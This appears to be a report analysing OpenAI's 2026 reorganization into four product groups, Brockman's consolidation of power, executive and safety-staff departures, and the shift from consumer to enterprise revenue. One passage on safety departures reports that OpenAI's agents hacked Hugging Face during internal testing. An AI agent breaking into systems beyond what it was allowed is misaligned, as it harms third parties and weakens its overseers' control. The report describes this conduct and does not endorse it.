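Shopping was the least settled of Alexander's three areas. In late 2025 OpenAI announced Instant Checkout, which was meant to let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. It struggled, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026).

On 10 June OpenAI and Visa announced a different approach, in which Visa would provide its payment network and security systems so that an AI agent could pay on a user's behalf. Fortune (2026) reports that Visa's earlier experiments with such payments had worked only with one retailer or a small group, while the new system could work with any business that accepts Visa.

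The user sets the limits on the agent's purchases. SiliconANGLE's *Visa partners with OpenAI to let AI agents make payments for users* (2026) mentions spending caps and tokenization, which replaces the card number with a substitute that is of little use to a thief. A parent might tell an agent to keep the house supplied with diapers for no more than $60 a month. The cap would block a $600 order but not a $55 order in the wrong size. A dispute over that order could be awkward, because the parent authorized the agent but never saw the purchase.

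Visa described its network as already embedded in ChatGPT. Axios, however, reported that the companies did not yet know exactly what users would see, and that it might resemble Apple Pay. The companies were also considering uses beyond shopping, such as letting a Codex agent buy extra computing power to finish a job. The June announcement is therefore better understood as an agreement to build payment infrastructure than as a new shopping feature, and much of that infrastructure would be as useful to Sottiaux's group as to Alexander's. It is unclear how many ChatGPT users could pay through it by early December.

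### Where the three areas meet

People often deal with health, money and shopping, the three areas Alexander oversees, together. Someone newly diagnosed with diabetes might ask ChatGPT to plan a week of meals, keep the cost under $120 and order the food. ChatGPT could use her medical records to choose suitable foods and her bank account data to check what she can afford, and an agent would have to pay for the order. OpenAI made an early connection between health and shopping in January, when it suggested using Instacart to turn meal plans from ChatGPT Health into shopping lists.

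Each product is fairly restricted by itself. Health cannot alter a medical record, and the finance tools cannot transfer money. These limits are less reassuring once one assistant can use all the products, because an agent with a payment card can act on what it has read in the records and accounts. A mistaken diagnosis could then lead to an order for the wrong supplements, and the order would reveal something about the customer's health to the shop. To catch that disclosure, OpenAI's checks on sharing would have to treat a shopping basket as medical information. These risks are more pressing with Dots, the agents that work while their owners are away, because there may be nobody watching when the order is placed.

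Giving medical and financial advice also creates legal risk. Doctors need licenses, and American law requires investment advisers to act in their clients' interests. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT does neither job, yet it gives ChatGPT the records that a doctor or adviser would ask for. Judges and regulators may give more weight to how people use the product than to the disclaimer, particularly if an agent carries out its own recommendation.

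### Alexander's record since May

Since the reorganization, Alexander seems to have spoken publicly about her products only once, at the July health briefing. Fierce Healthcare still called her vice president of health products, two months after she took over the wider consumer group. That may have been an outdated title from a press kit, or OpenAI may have added shopping and finance to her duties without changing her title. She does not appear to have spoken publicly about shopping or finance.

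It is also unclear whether Alexander is responsible for products used by doctors. OpenAI sells hospitals a separate version, ChatGPT for Healthcare, which supports HIPAA compliance. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* that this version would have agents that can operate other healthcare software. The product fits Turley's enterprise group better than a consumer group, but it was part of Alexander's original job.

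OpenAI does not seem to have announced that Alexander has left or changed jobs. On 30 October, the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 described Karan Singhal as the head of OpenAI's health division in *OpenAI健康板块负责人：AI医疗健康的上限和下限*. Singhal may have taken over health while Alexander kept the rest of her job, or he may have reported to her or led the research behind the products. The article does not mention her leaving. She probably still ran consumer products in early December, but the last clear evidence of her work at OpenAI is from July.

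## Changes in OpenAI's leadership from June to December 2026

When Brockman divided OpenAI's products into four groups in May, the company still expected Simo to come back. By mid-August she had given up her post, the former chief operating officer and the revenue chief were leaving, and Brockman was running most of the company day to day. Sottiaux, Turley and Alexander kept the same official jobs, as far as outsiders know, but Brockman, their boss, became much more powerful.

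### Simo's exit

Simo announced on 9 July, the day ChatGPT Work came out, that she would not return to her job. After three months of leave, she expected her recovery to be longer and more complicated than she had hoped. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job*, she has postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, which affects heart rate, blood flow and energy. She learned in 2019 that she had it, and it had recently become much worse. She stayed at OpenAI as a part-time adviser.

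OpenAI split Fidji Simo's responsibilities three ways and left product strategy with Brockman. PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) presented this as a new appointment, but he had run products since April, and officially since May. Simo's departure meant that nobody was now expected to take the products back from him. Until July, a product leader who disliked one of Brockman's decisions could hope that Simo would reverse it in the autumn. OpenAI had never explained how the two would share the work after her return.

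Alexander also lost the senior executive whose experience was closest to hers. Both women had come from Facebook's consumer apps, while Brockman was an engineer.

### New people in sales and communications

Lightcap announced his departure on 11 August. He had joined OpenAI in 2018 as chief financial officer, became chief operating officer in 2022, and set up its first finance, legal, personnel, security and sales teams. He wanted to "start something new" and said he was "not going far", but did not describe the new venture (Forlini, 2026, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*). His exit had little direct effect on the product groups because he had given up his operating duties in April.

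Two days later OpenAI replaced Dresser as chief revenue officer. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) thanked her for building the sales team and wrote that she would leave "to pursue other opportunities" after a transition period. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*, published in November, reports that Brockman phoned her in August to tell her that her time at the company was ending. She had been in the job for eight months. Altman may well have agreed to the decision beforehand, but the call suggests that Brockman already had authority over sales.

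Her successor, Dali Rajic, had been president and chief operating officer of Wiz, a cybersecurity company that Google had recently bought. He had held the same two posts at Zscaler, another security company, and before that led sales at AppDynamics, which makes software for monitoring other software. *OpenAI's new revenue chief has a simple mission* (Garfinkle, 2026) describes him as one of the most disciplined and successful enterprise sales leaders in the technology industry.

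Brockman said Rajic would turn what OpenAI had learned into "repeatable execution". In sales, this usually means recording how each customer moves from a first meeting to a signed contract, finding which steps work, and having every team follow them. The approach suits ChatGPT subscriptions, which are much the same for every company. It is harder to apply to OpenAI Presence, because engineers have to set up each customer's agents individually.

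Rajic started on 24 August and soon hired people he knew. On 17 September OpenAI made Brian McCarthy vice president of worldwide sales, a new post. McCarthy had led sales at Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, and kept that role when SpaceX bought the company in August. He had worked under Rajic at AppDynamics in 2017 and 2018. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales*, adds that both men were at AppDynamics while it prepared to go public, and that Cisco bought the company a day before the planned listing. A source told her that Rajic had also recruited two sales executives from the data company Snowflake. OpenAI also partnered with Chad Peets and RPT Partners to help build the sales organization.

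These changes meant that Turley had to build working relationships with new colleagues. Zoph had left in June, and by late September two newcomers led the sales staff. New sales leaders often have their own views on which customers to pursue and which missing features are losing the company contracts. If Rajic chose to focus on banks, for example, a team that had spent the summer on hospitals might have to rearrange its work.

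OpenAI made its last major hire of the year in communications, announcing on 3 November that Jill Hazelbaker, Uber's president and head of corporate affairs, would become its chief corporate affairs officer and report to Brockman. The previous communications chief, Hannah Wong, had left in January, and Chris Lehane had led the team since then. According to *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* (Forlini, 2026), Hazelbaker had turned the job down in the spring. She was due to start in early December.

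The decision to have her report to Brockman shows that his responsibilities were still growing in November and had spread beyond building and selling products. Altman would have been a natural choice because he is OpenAI's best-known public figure.

### What Brockman ran and what Altman kept

By late August, Brockman was effectively OpenAI's day-to-day operational leader, according to The Verge. He oversaw data center construction as well as the four product groups. Field did not think Brockman had planned to gather so much power. Executives changed jobs and then left, and their work came to him. For instance, part of the chief operating officer's work passed from Lightcap to Dresser in April and from Dresser to Brockman in August.

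Accounts differ on when Brockman gained control of sales. *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman* (Parekh, 2026), which summarizes a longer Verge article, describes the "scaling" arm he received as nearly the whole commercial operation. If that is right, he may have been in charge of Dresser's staff since May. Other reports on the May changes do not mention sales, which suggests a later date. Either way, he was announcing the new revenue chief by mid-August.

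Altman kept the title of chief executive and a few direct reports. Field said that Altman was concentrating on the planned share listing, the company's direction and long-term research. Her list of Brockman's responsibilities does not include research. Altman also sits on the board, but Brockman apparently does not, since he is not among the eight directors listed in The Information's July organization chart. Brockman's authority therefore depends heavily on Altman's support.

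The same chart describes Brockman as spending most of his time writing code. This was probably out of date, since he had been running products for three months. In September he told Stratechery that he had learned to help a team without being "hands on keyboard", and that giving up something he loved had been difficult. He was also becoming more visible outside the company, and that week he was the main public face of the GPT-6 Astra launch.

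Sottiaux, Turley, Alexander and Raji reported to Brockman, who reported to Altman. Simo had previously held the same place between the product leaders and Altman, but she had run products and business without the data centers, which Brockman also ran.

Suppose an airline wants agents for 10,000 employees by January. Rajic's staff want to sign the contract, Sottiaux's engineers need to connect the agents to the airline's booking system, and someone has to find enough chips to run them. Under Simo, finding the chips would have required help from another part of the company. Brockman can approve the whole plan himself, unless it takes computing power that Altman has promised to the researchers.

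The arrangement should make decisions faster, but it leaves the product leaders with fewer ways to challenge those decisions. If Alexander thinks a health feature is losing out to a sales project, and Brockman disagrees, she can appeal only to Altman, Brockman's longtime ally. Each group head also has to compete for Brockman's limited time with the others, the sales and communications chiefs, and the people building data centers.

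Field could imagine Brockman becoming chief executive if, for example, the share listing went badly and Altman moved to a less operational role. She did not expect Altman to give up the job easily. She also thought Brockman's large donations to groups supporting President Trump would help OpenAI in Washington but damage his standing with some employees.

### Two accounts of the departures

People close to OpenAI gave Axios a favorable explanation of the recent changes. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* attributed them more to strategy than to the general competition for AI talent. One source said the departures cleared out underperforming leaders and were long overdue. Another described Brockman as "a founder in founder mode" who was meeting more customers and teams than ever before. Brockman hoped his new leadership team would help OpenAI overtake Anthropic in sales to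 companies.

This explanation fits Dresser best, because Brockman ended her time in the job and had a replacement ready, but it does not fit Simo, who left because she was ill. Lightcap's case is harder to judge because OpenAI had already moved him out of the operating job in April, which may have made leaving more attractive, but he presented the decision as his own and spoke warmly of the company. The unnamed sources may also have wanted to make a difficult month look planned.

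People who study how technology companies prepare for a listing told The Verge that changes among senior executives are normal at that stage. They said that so many exits in such a short time were unusual, because companies know how bad this looks. Investors deciding whether to buy shares want to know who will run the business, and OpenAI was changing its head of sales ahead of a listing expected in 2027.

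Field suggested that OpenAI could save money by leaving some senior posts empty, and Parekh added that fewer layers of management would speed up decisions. Both arguments are plausible for Simo and Lightcap, whose old jobs OpenAI divided among other people, but they don't fit sales well, because the company replaced Dresser immediately and created another senior post within weeks.

Money may also help explain the timing of the departures, though there is no evidence that it caused any particular one. OpenAI had recently organized a buyout of employees' shares, and two former employees told Forlini that many people had made around $10 million. Someone who can already sell shares has less reason to wait for the listing. Google DeepMind also lost its leader when Demis Hassabis stepped down in the same week that Lightcap announced his exit.

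Asked on CNBC about the turnover, Brockman called OpenAI "a very resilient organization" and said that he and Altman had been constants through several groups of leaders. Field thought he more or less had to say this. She expected employees to find it unsettling and unproductive to keep changing teams and bosses, even if the new structure was better in the long run.

The two accounts are compatible, since Brockman may have had good reasons to replace some executives and the number of changes may still have worried investors. The favorable account would be more convincing if OpenAI had shown what Dresser failed to do. The Information describes the company's growth under her as promising, and OpenAI credited her with laying the foundation of its commercial success.

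### Departures from safety and ethics posts

Several people responsible for safety and ethics left in the same months. Heidecke's exit was public by 11 July, two days after Simo's announcement, when Jackson Chen reported it for Engadget in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) described it as part of the wider leadership shake-up. Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams, also left in July.

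On 10 August the Financial Times reported that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left after less than a year. OpenAI had not publicly announced her departure. Axios reported that Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, had also left by the middle of the month.

The direct evidence linking these exits to the product reorganization is weak, although both happened while OpenAI was concentrating on revenue. Achiam had led the Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in February after 16 months, according to the online essay *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026). That was three months before Brockman created the product groups. Heidecke left as OpenAI combined safety with research, a change separate from the product reorganization. The reports give no reason for Bakalar's or Agarwal's departure.

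There may still be an indirect link. A company preparing for a listing might want fewer senior posts everywhere, including in safety. It might also value caution less while trying to catch up with a competitor. But nothing in these reports suggests that Sottiaux, Turley or Alexander asked for the changes or gained any authority over safety from them.

The timing was still bad for the product groups. Later in July, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing. Wired reported, according to Axios, that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were then going through a messy reorganization. Sottiaux's group was about to offer people agents with access to their email and files, so it needed experienced safety staff to judge whether the models would stay within their instructions.

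OpenAI could still stop a release, as the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra showed. Jain was head of safety by then, but it is unclear how her job relates to that of the vice president who oversees research and safety. In November a headline in The Information linked Brockman's push into cybersecurity to "a Showdown Over AI Safety". This suggests that his commercial plans conflicted with safety concerns by then, but it does not show that this conflict caused the summer's departures.

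### The four product groups in December 2026

There does not seem to be a public list of the four group heads from December, so the table gives the latest clear evidence for each.

| Product group | Head named in May | Latest clear evidence | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core product and platform | Thibault Sottiaux | October, as head of ChatGPT, also responsible for Codex and Dots | Very probably unchanged |
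| Enterprise products | Nick Turley | June, as head of "enterprise industries" | Unconfirmed; a later conference profile calls Alexander Embiricos head of enterprise product |
| Consumer products | Ashley Alexander | July, speaking for OpenAI about health | Probably unchanged, though Karan Singhal may have taken over health |
| Core infrastructure, ads, data science and growth | Vijaye Raji | May, at the reorganization | Unconfirmed |

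Raji's position is the least documented. In late August, Field still described a group with the same responsibilities but did not say who led it.

None of the four appears on the several lists of departures that reporters compiled in August. This is fairly good evidence that all four were still at OpenAI that month, because the lists included people much less prominent than Turley. It is weaker evidence that they had kept the same jobs, and no evidence about the autumn. Bakalar's case also shows that a senior employee can leave OpenAI without an announcement.

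## What the division suggests about OpenAI's priorities

In his memo of 15 May, Brockman explained why OpenAI was combining its agents, but the passages reporters quoted don't explain why it also created separate enterprise and consumer groups. There are at least four possible explanations. OpenAI may be putting business customers first. It may instead be putting the shared agent first and treating companies and consumers as two markets for it. It may have mainly wanted to simplify the company and fill empty posts before selling shares to the public. Or it may still regard consumer products as what sets it apart from Anthropic, even as it pursues business sales.

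An organization chart is weak evidence for choosing among these possibilities. It shows who can make decisions and who needs approval, but not how much money, staff or computing power each group has. OpenAI has not published those figures.

OpenAI's decision to close Sora revealed far more about how much the company valued it than Sora's place under research did. Friar called the closure "a little heartbreaking" and said the company's next model needed enough computing power, according to HCAMag's *OpenAI targets workplace professionals as enterprise AI demand surges*. When it had to choose, OpenAI preferred a new general model to a consumer app. Outsiders rarely hear about such choices, but they know more about revenue because OpenAI's executives disclosed several figures during 2026.

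### How enterprise revenue overtook consumer revenue

In October 2024, Friar said roughly 75% of OpenAI's revenue came from consumers paying for ChatGPT, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI CFO says 75 per cent of its revenue comes from paying*. By April 2026, businesses provided more than 40%, and Dresser expected them to match consumers' share by the end of the year.

Equal revenue from businesses and consumers was a demanding target. Suppose OpenAI earns $40 from businesses and $60 from consumers. If consumer revenue stays flat, business revenue has to rise by 50% to match it. If consumer revenue rises by 20%, to $72, business revenue has to rise by 80%.

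OpenAI's enterprise revenue passed its consumer revenue earlier than expected. Friar told shareholders about the change on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. The split had been "60-40" in consumers' favor at the start of the year. The company's run rate, which projects its current sales over a full year, had reached $40 billion, about twice the figure a year earlier.

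Much of the change came in July, when the total run rate rose 20% and the enterprise run rate rose 32%, according to 杨 in *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲*. If enterprise and consumer revenue were exactly equal at the end of July, consumer revenue must have grown by about 10% that month. The ratio of enterprise to consumer revenue would then have risen 20% in July, compared with only about 25% over the previous six months combined.

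The gap then seems to have widened. OpenAI says its enterprise run rate doubled in the third quarter. Again assuming that enterprise and consumer revenue were each running at $20 billion a year at the end of July, enterprise revenue would have risen from about $15 billion a year at the end of June to $30 billion at the end of September. The total was then about $50 billion, which leaves roughly $20 billion for consumers, no higher than at the end of July. This is only an estimate, because OpenAI has not published the split. It fits Brockman's statement on 4 November, however. 凤凰网's *OpenAI总裁称公司大部分收入来自企业销售，预计2027年做好上市准备* (2026), citing Reuters, reports him saying that most revenue now came from enterprise sales.

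OpenAI therefore appears to have met the parity target, at least at its current rate of sales. Revenue for the whole of 2026 could still be close to even, because consumers paid more than businesses for roughly the first half of the year. OpenAI also hasn't said exactly what it counts as enterprise revenue. A programmer who uses Codex at work but pays for a personal subscription could reasonably be counted as either a consumer or an enterprise customer.

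### The case for business customers

This growth is the best evidence that business customers come first for OpenAI. The company supported it by hiring experienced sales executives over the summer and cutting prices across its models. In September, The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reported that Anthropic was taking a hard line on discounts for companies that had used up the tokens they had bought, while OpenAI was more flexible. OpenAI probably wants business customers badly if it is willing to accept lower prices to win them.

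OpenAI had good reason to prioritize business customers, because it had been losing its share of their spending. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that owns a stake in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on language models. It estimated OpenAI's share at 27%, down from 50% two years earlier, and Google's at 21%. Menlo profits if Anthropic looks strong, so its estimates need independent support.

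Some support came in the spring of 2026, when Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI said that Anthropic seemed to be growing much faster than OpenAI and could overtake it. In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue exceeded OpenAI's for the first time, and Anthropic made a small operating profit, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The comparison covers all revenue, not just sales to companies, but Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. However, according to The Verge's August interview, neither company had published full accounts, so outsiders could not check how Anthropic calculated its profit.

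Brockman later admitted that the first half of the year had been hard. *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026) attributes the third-quarter recovery to products such as GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's revenue that quarter reached $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second.

The main problem with this reading is that most of the enterprise revenue must come from products in Sottiaux's core group, not Turley's. A company organizing itself around business customers would be more likely to put the business products, the engineers who build them and the sales staff under one executive. At OpenAI, only Brockman oversees all three.

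Fast growth in enterprise revenue also does not prove that OpenAI favored enterprise projects when it allocated computing power. Companies may have wanted the agent more than individual users did, and been able to pay more for it.

### The case for the shared agent

The structure best fits the shared-agent reading, because OpenAI combined its three largest products under one person and made the other product leaders responsible for customer groups and subject areas rather than major products. The July figures also fit this reading, since enterprise revenue jumped in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT Work and GPT-5.6, which serve both businesses and consumers but came from outside the enterprise and consumer groups.

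Dresser made the commercial argument for this approach before the reorganization. In her April note, she wrote that one of OpenAI's biggest advantages was its ability to connect personal and professional use. Many employees already knew how ChatGPT worked before their employer bought it. An accountant who already asks ChatGPT about recipes at home needs much less training and persuasion than one given unfamiliar software. OpenAI keeps this advantage only if the product at work closely resembles the one at home, which is easier with a single application.

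When consumer and business customers share a product, its failures can reduce sales to both. At the end of November, OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. That implies a target of around $62 billion. Both consumers and companies had spent less than OpenAI expected in October and November, and people familiar with the figures blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles*.

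GPT-6.2 can hardly explain all of this, because OpenAI only introduced it in November. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but canceled it after poor safety results, so customers who might have paid for a much better agent that month had nothing new to buy. No source says the cancellation lost OpenAI sales, but if it did, it cost the company more than it seemed to at the time and is stronger evidence that safety can override commercial plans.

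The stall suggests that customers were paying for the quality of the model more than for the convenience of having everything in one place. The Next Web reported that Friar told shareholders business customers were now looking at "cost per unit of intelligence" rather than letting employees run up large bills. A company that buys this way can switch its programmers to a rival's agent as soon as that agent does the same job for less. Merging ChatGPT and Codex does not prevent that, although it may make switching harder once a company has connected its documents and permissions.

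A more basic objection is that a shared agent may be a means to some other goal. OpenAI could build one to earn business revenue, to keep its private users, or because it cannot afford three separate engineering efforts. The core group's size and central position show that the agent matters a great deal, but not which customers OpenAI would favor if their wishes conflicted. For example, a bank may want an agent that constantly asks permission, while a student may want one that never does. Sottiaux can offer both as settings, but he would have to choose between them if he had only enough engineers to improve one.

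### The case for a tidier company

The dates support the more practical explanation. OpenAI filed confidentially for a share listing on 8 June, about three and a half weeks after the reorganization. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put the company's value at $852 billion. Filing confidentially means giving the American securities regulator a draft prospectus that the public cannot yet see. Lawyers and bankers would have been working on OpenAI's draft for some time before June, and it had to describe how the company was organized.

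The website Tech Jacks Solutions argued in May that combining two product lines under a well-known co-founder would give investors a simpler story, with one team and one platform, though it noted that this might look neater on paper than in practice. Speaking about OpenAI's reshuffles in general, Field told The Verge that the planned listing was "absolutely behind a ton of these changes". OpenAI also needed to fill the gaps left by Simo, Narayanan and Lightcap.

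But OpenAI did not need to move Turley just to fill empty posts. He could have kept ChatGPT while Sottiaux stayed at Codex and a new manager took over business products. OpenAI chose a more disruptive arrangement that gave three of the four group heads substantially different work. Brockman had also started on the super app in March, before Simo's leave created the largest vacancy. The listing may explain why OpenAI acted in May rather than later in the year, but not why it combined Codex and ChatGPT.

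In May, press reports pointed to an OpenAI listing in the second half of 2026. By November the company had postponed it and was raising private money instead, and Brockman said at a Wall Street Journal conference that he thought OpenAI would be ready in 2027. Anthropic might list first, possibly before the end of 2026. As of early December, OpenAI had not announced a date.

*OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was also struggling to complete a $20 billion private funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had already reduced both figures from its earlier plans. It expected to use up as much as $45 billion in cash during 2026, more than the roughly $35 billion it expected in revenue.

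OpenAI's adjusted operating loss fell from 150% of revenue in the second quarter to 109% in the third, according to 杨 (2026), in *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标*. Because revenue grew so much, though, the loss in dollars seems to have increased slightly, from about $10 billion to about $11 billion. Investors would presumably also ask about the forecast for 2027, which 中财网's *OpenAI IPO前弃用户指标 全力以收入为北极星* (2026) gives as $105 billion. At the November rate, OpenAI would earn less than half of that.

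A public prospectus could eventually settle some questions about the four groups. American accounting rules require listed companies to report results for the main parts of the business in roughly the way their top managers review them. Investors should therefore see separate profits for enterprise and consumer products if OpenAI's managers review them separately, but the prospectus may contain a single set of figures if they treat the company as one business. In that case, the product groups may matter less to OpenAI's finances than their titles suggest.

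### The case for consumer products

By August, Field saw a slight change of direction. Earlier in the year OpenAI had talked almost entirely about enterprise and coding. It was now also getting advice that it could not go public as a lagging copy of Anthropic and should emphasize consumer products and hardware. An attorney told her that OpenAI needed both to succeed with investors (The Verge). Field compared ChatGPT to Kleenex because people use the name for AI chatbots in general.

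ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and 100 million paying subscribers in December, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Since March, weekly users had increased by about a third and subscribers had roughly doubled, so about one user in 12 now paid, up from about one in 18. OpenAI has hardly neglected ChatGPT, even if enterprise revenue grew faster.

The other users may become valuable through advertising. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February, and by mid-August they were bringing in close to $1 billion a year, The Next Web reported. This was quick growth for a new business, but only about 2.5% of the company's run rate. It came to about $1 a year for each of roughly a billion weekly users, while a subscriber on the $20-a-month plan pays $240 a year. If OpenAI showed ads to only some users, it earned more from each of those. In December the company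 said the ad business was growing rapidly but gave no new total.

To earn much more from advertising, OpenAI has to compete with Google, which has sold ads next to search results for over two decades and has a strong chatbot too. Altman said in a summer interview that OpenAI had deliberately copied the simplicity of Google's search box, an idea he credited to the investor Peter Thiel. Simo, who had worked on making money from Facebook's app, looked like the right person to add advertising, but she left before it became significant.

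The organization chart also gives consumer products little weight. ChatGPT is outside Alexander's group, and none of the reported descriptions of the four groups mentions the hardware project with Jony Ive, the other half of the advice Field described. A consumer strategy that depends on ChatGPT and a new device would therefore be mostly outside the consumer group.

The advice also came from people thinking about how OpenAI would look to investors. A company can tell the market that its consumer brand makes it special and still use most of its new chips to serve business customers. More free users mean higher costs, since every question takes computing power. HCAMag, citing the Canadian Press, reported in the spring that about 95% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing, and treated this as a reason for OpenAI to focus on business customers.

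### Revenue before users

On Thursday 3 December Brockman told staff in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" would replace the number of users as OpenAI's most important measure. He called weekly users a "proxy metric" and wrote that such measures "require a second step to turn into revenue", according to Constantin. He said employees should consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it, and most projects should aim for results in about six months rather than two years.

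Discounting means treating money as worth less the later it arrives. The reports on the memo do not give a rate, but suppose OpenAI uses 20% a year. A project that brings in $100 million in six months is then worth about $91 million today. One that brings in $120 million in two years is worth about $83 million, so the smaller, faster project is worth more. A higher rate would favor quick projects even more.

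In May, Brockman wanted to bring agents to ChatGPT's scale, a goal most easily measured in users. Seven months later, he told employees not to pursue user numbers for their own sake. This is the strongest evidence against the view that OpenAI puts consumer products first, because OpenAI's clearest advantage over Anthropic is the size of its audience. The evidence is not conclusive, since a person familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the company still intended to increase its weekly users.

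The memo does not explicitly put enterprise ahead of consumers either. Revenue from advertisers and individual subscribers counts as much as revenue from banks. When reporters asked about the missed target, OpenAI pointed to enterprise sales, advertising and cybersecurity as promising areas, which cover both markets. Brockman described keeping OpenAI's general reasoning models among the best in the world as its most sustained investment and the expected basis of its revenue for the next two years (凤凰网). Those models power every product, which fits the shared-agent reading better than either reading based on a type of customer.

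He also connected the new measure to computing power, writing that the more efficient OpenAI became, the more it could "put compute to revenue-generating purposes" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*). If managers apply this strictly, it will affect the product groups unequally. A company's contract for agents produces revenue that Sottiaux or Turley can point to within months. Alexander's health features are free to American adults, and OpenAI has promised not to use connected medical records to target ads. To win computing power for the features, she would have to show that they lead people to subscribe or stay subscribed. Raji's group could test this, but such an effect may take longer than six months to appear.
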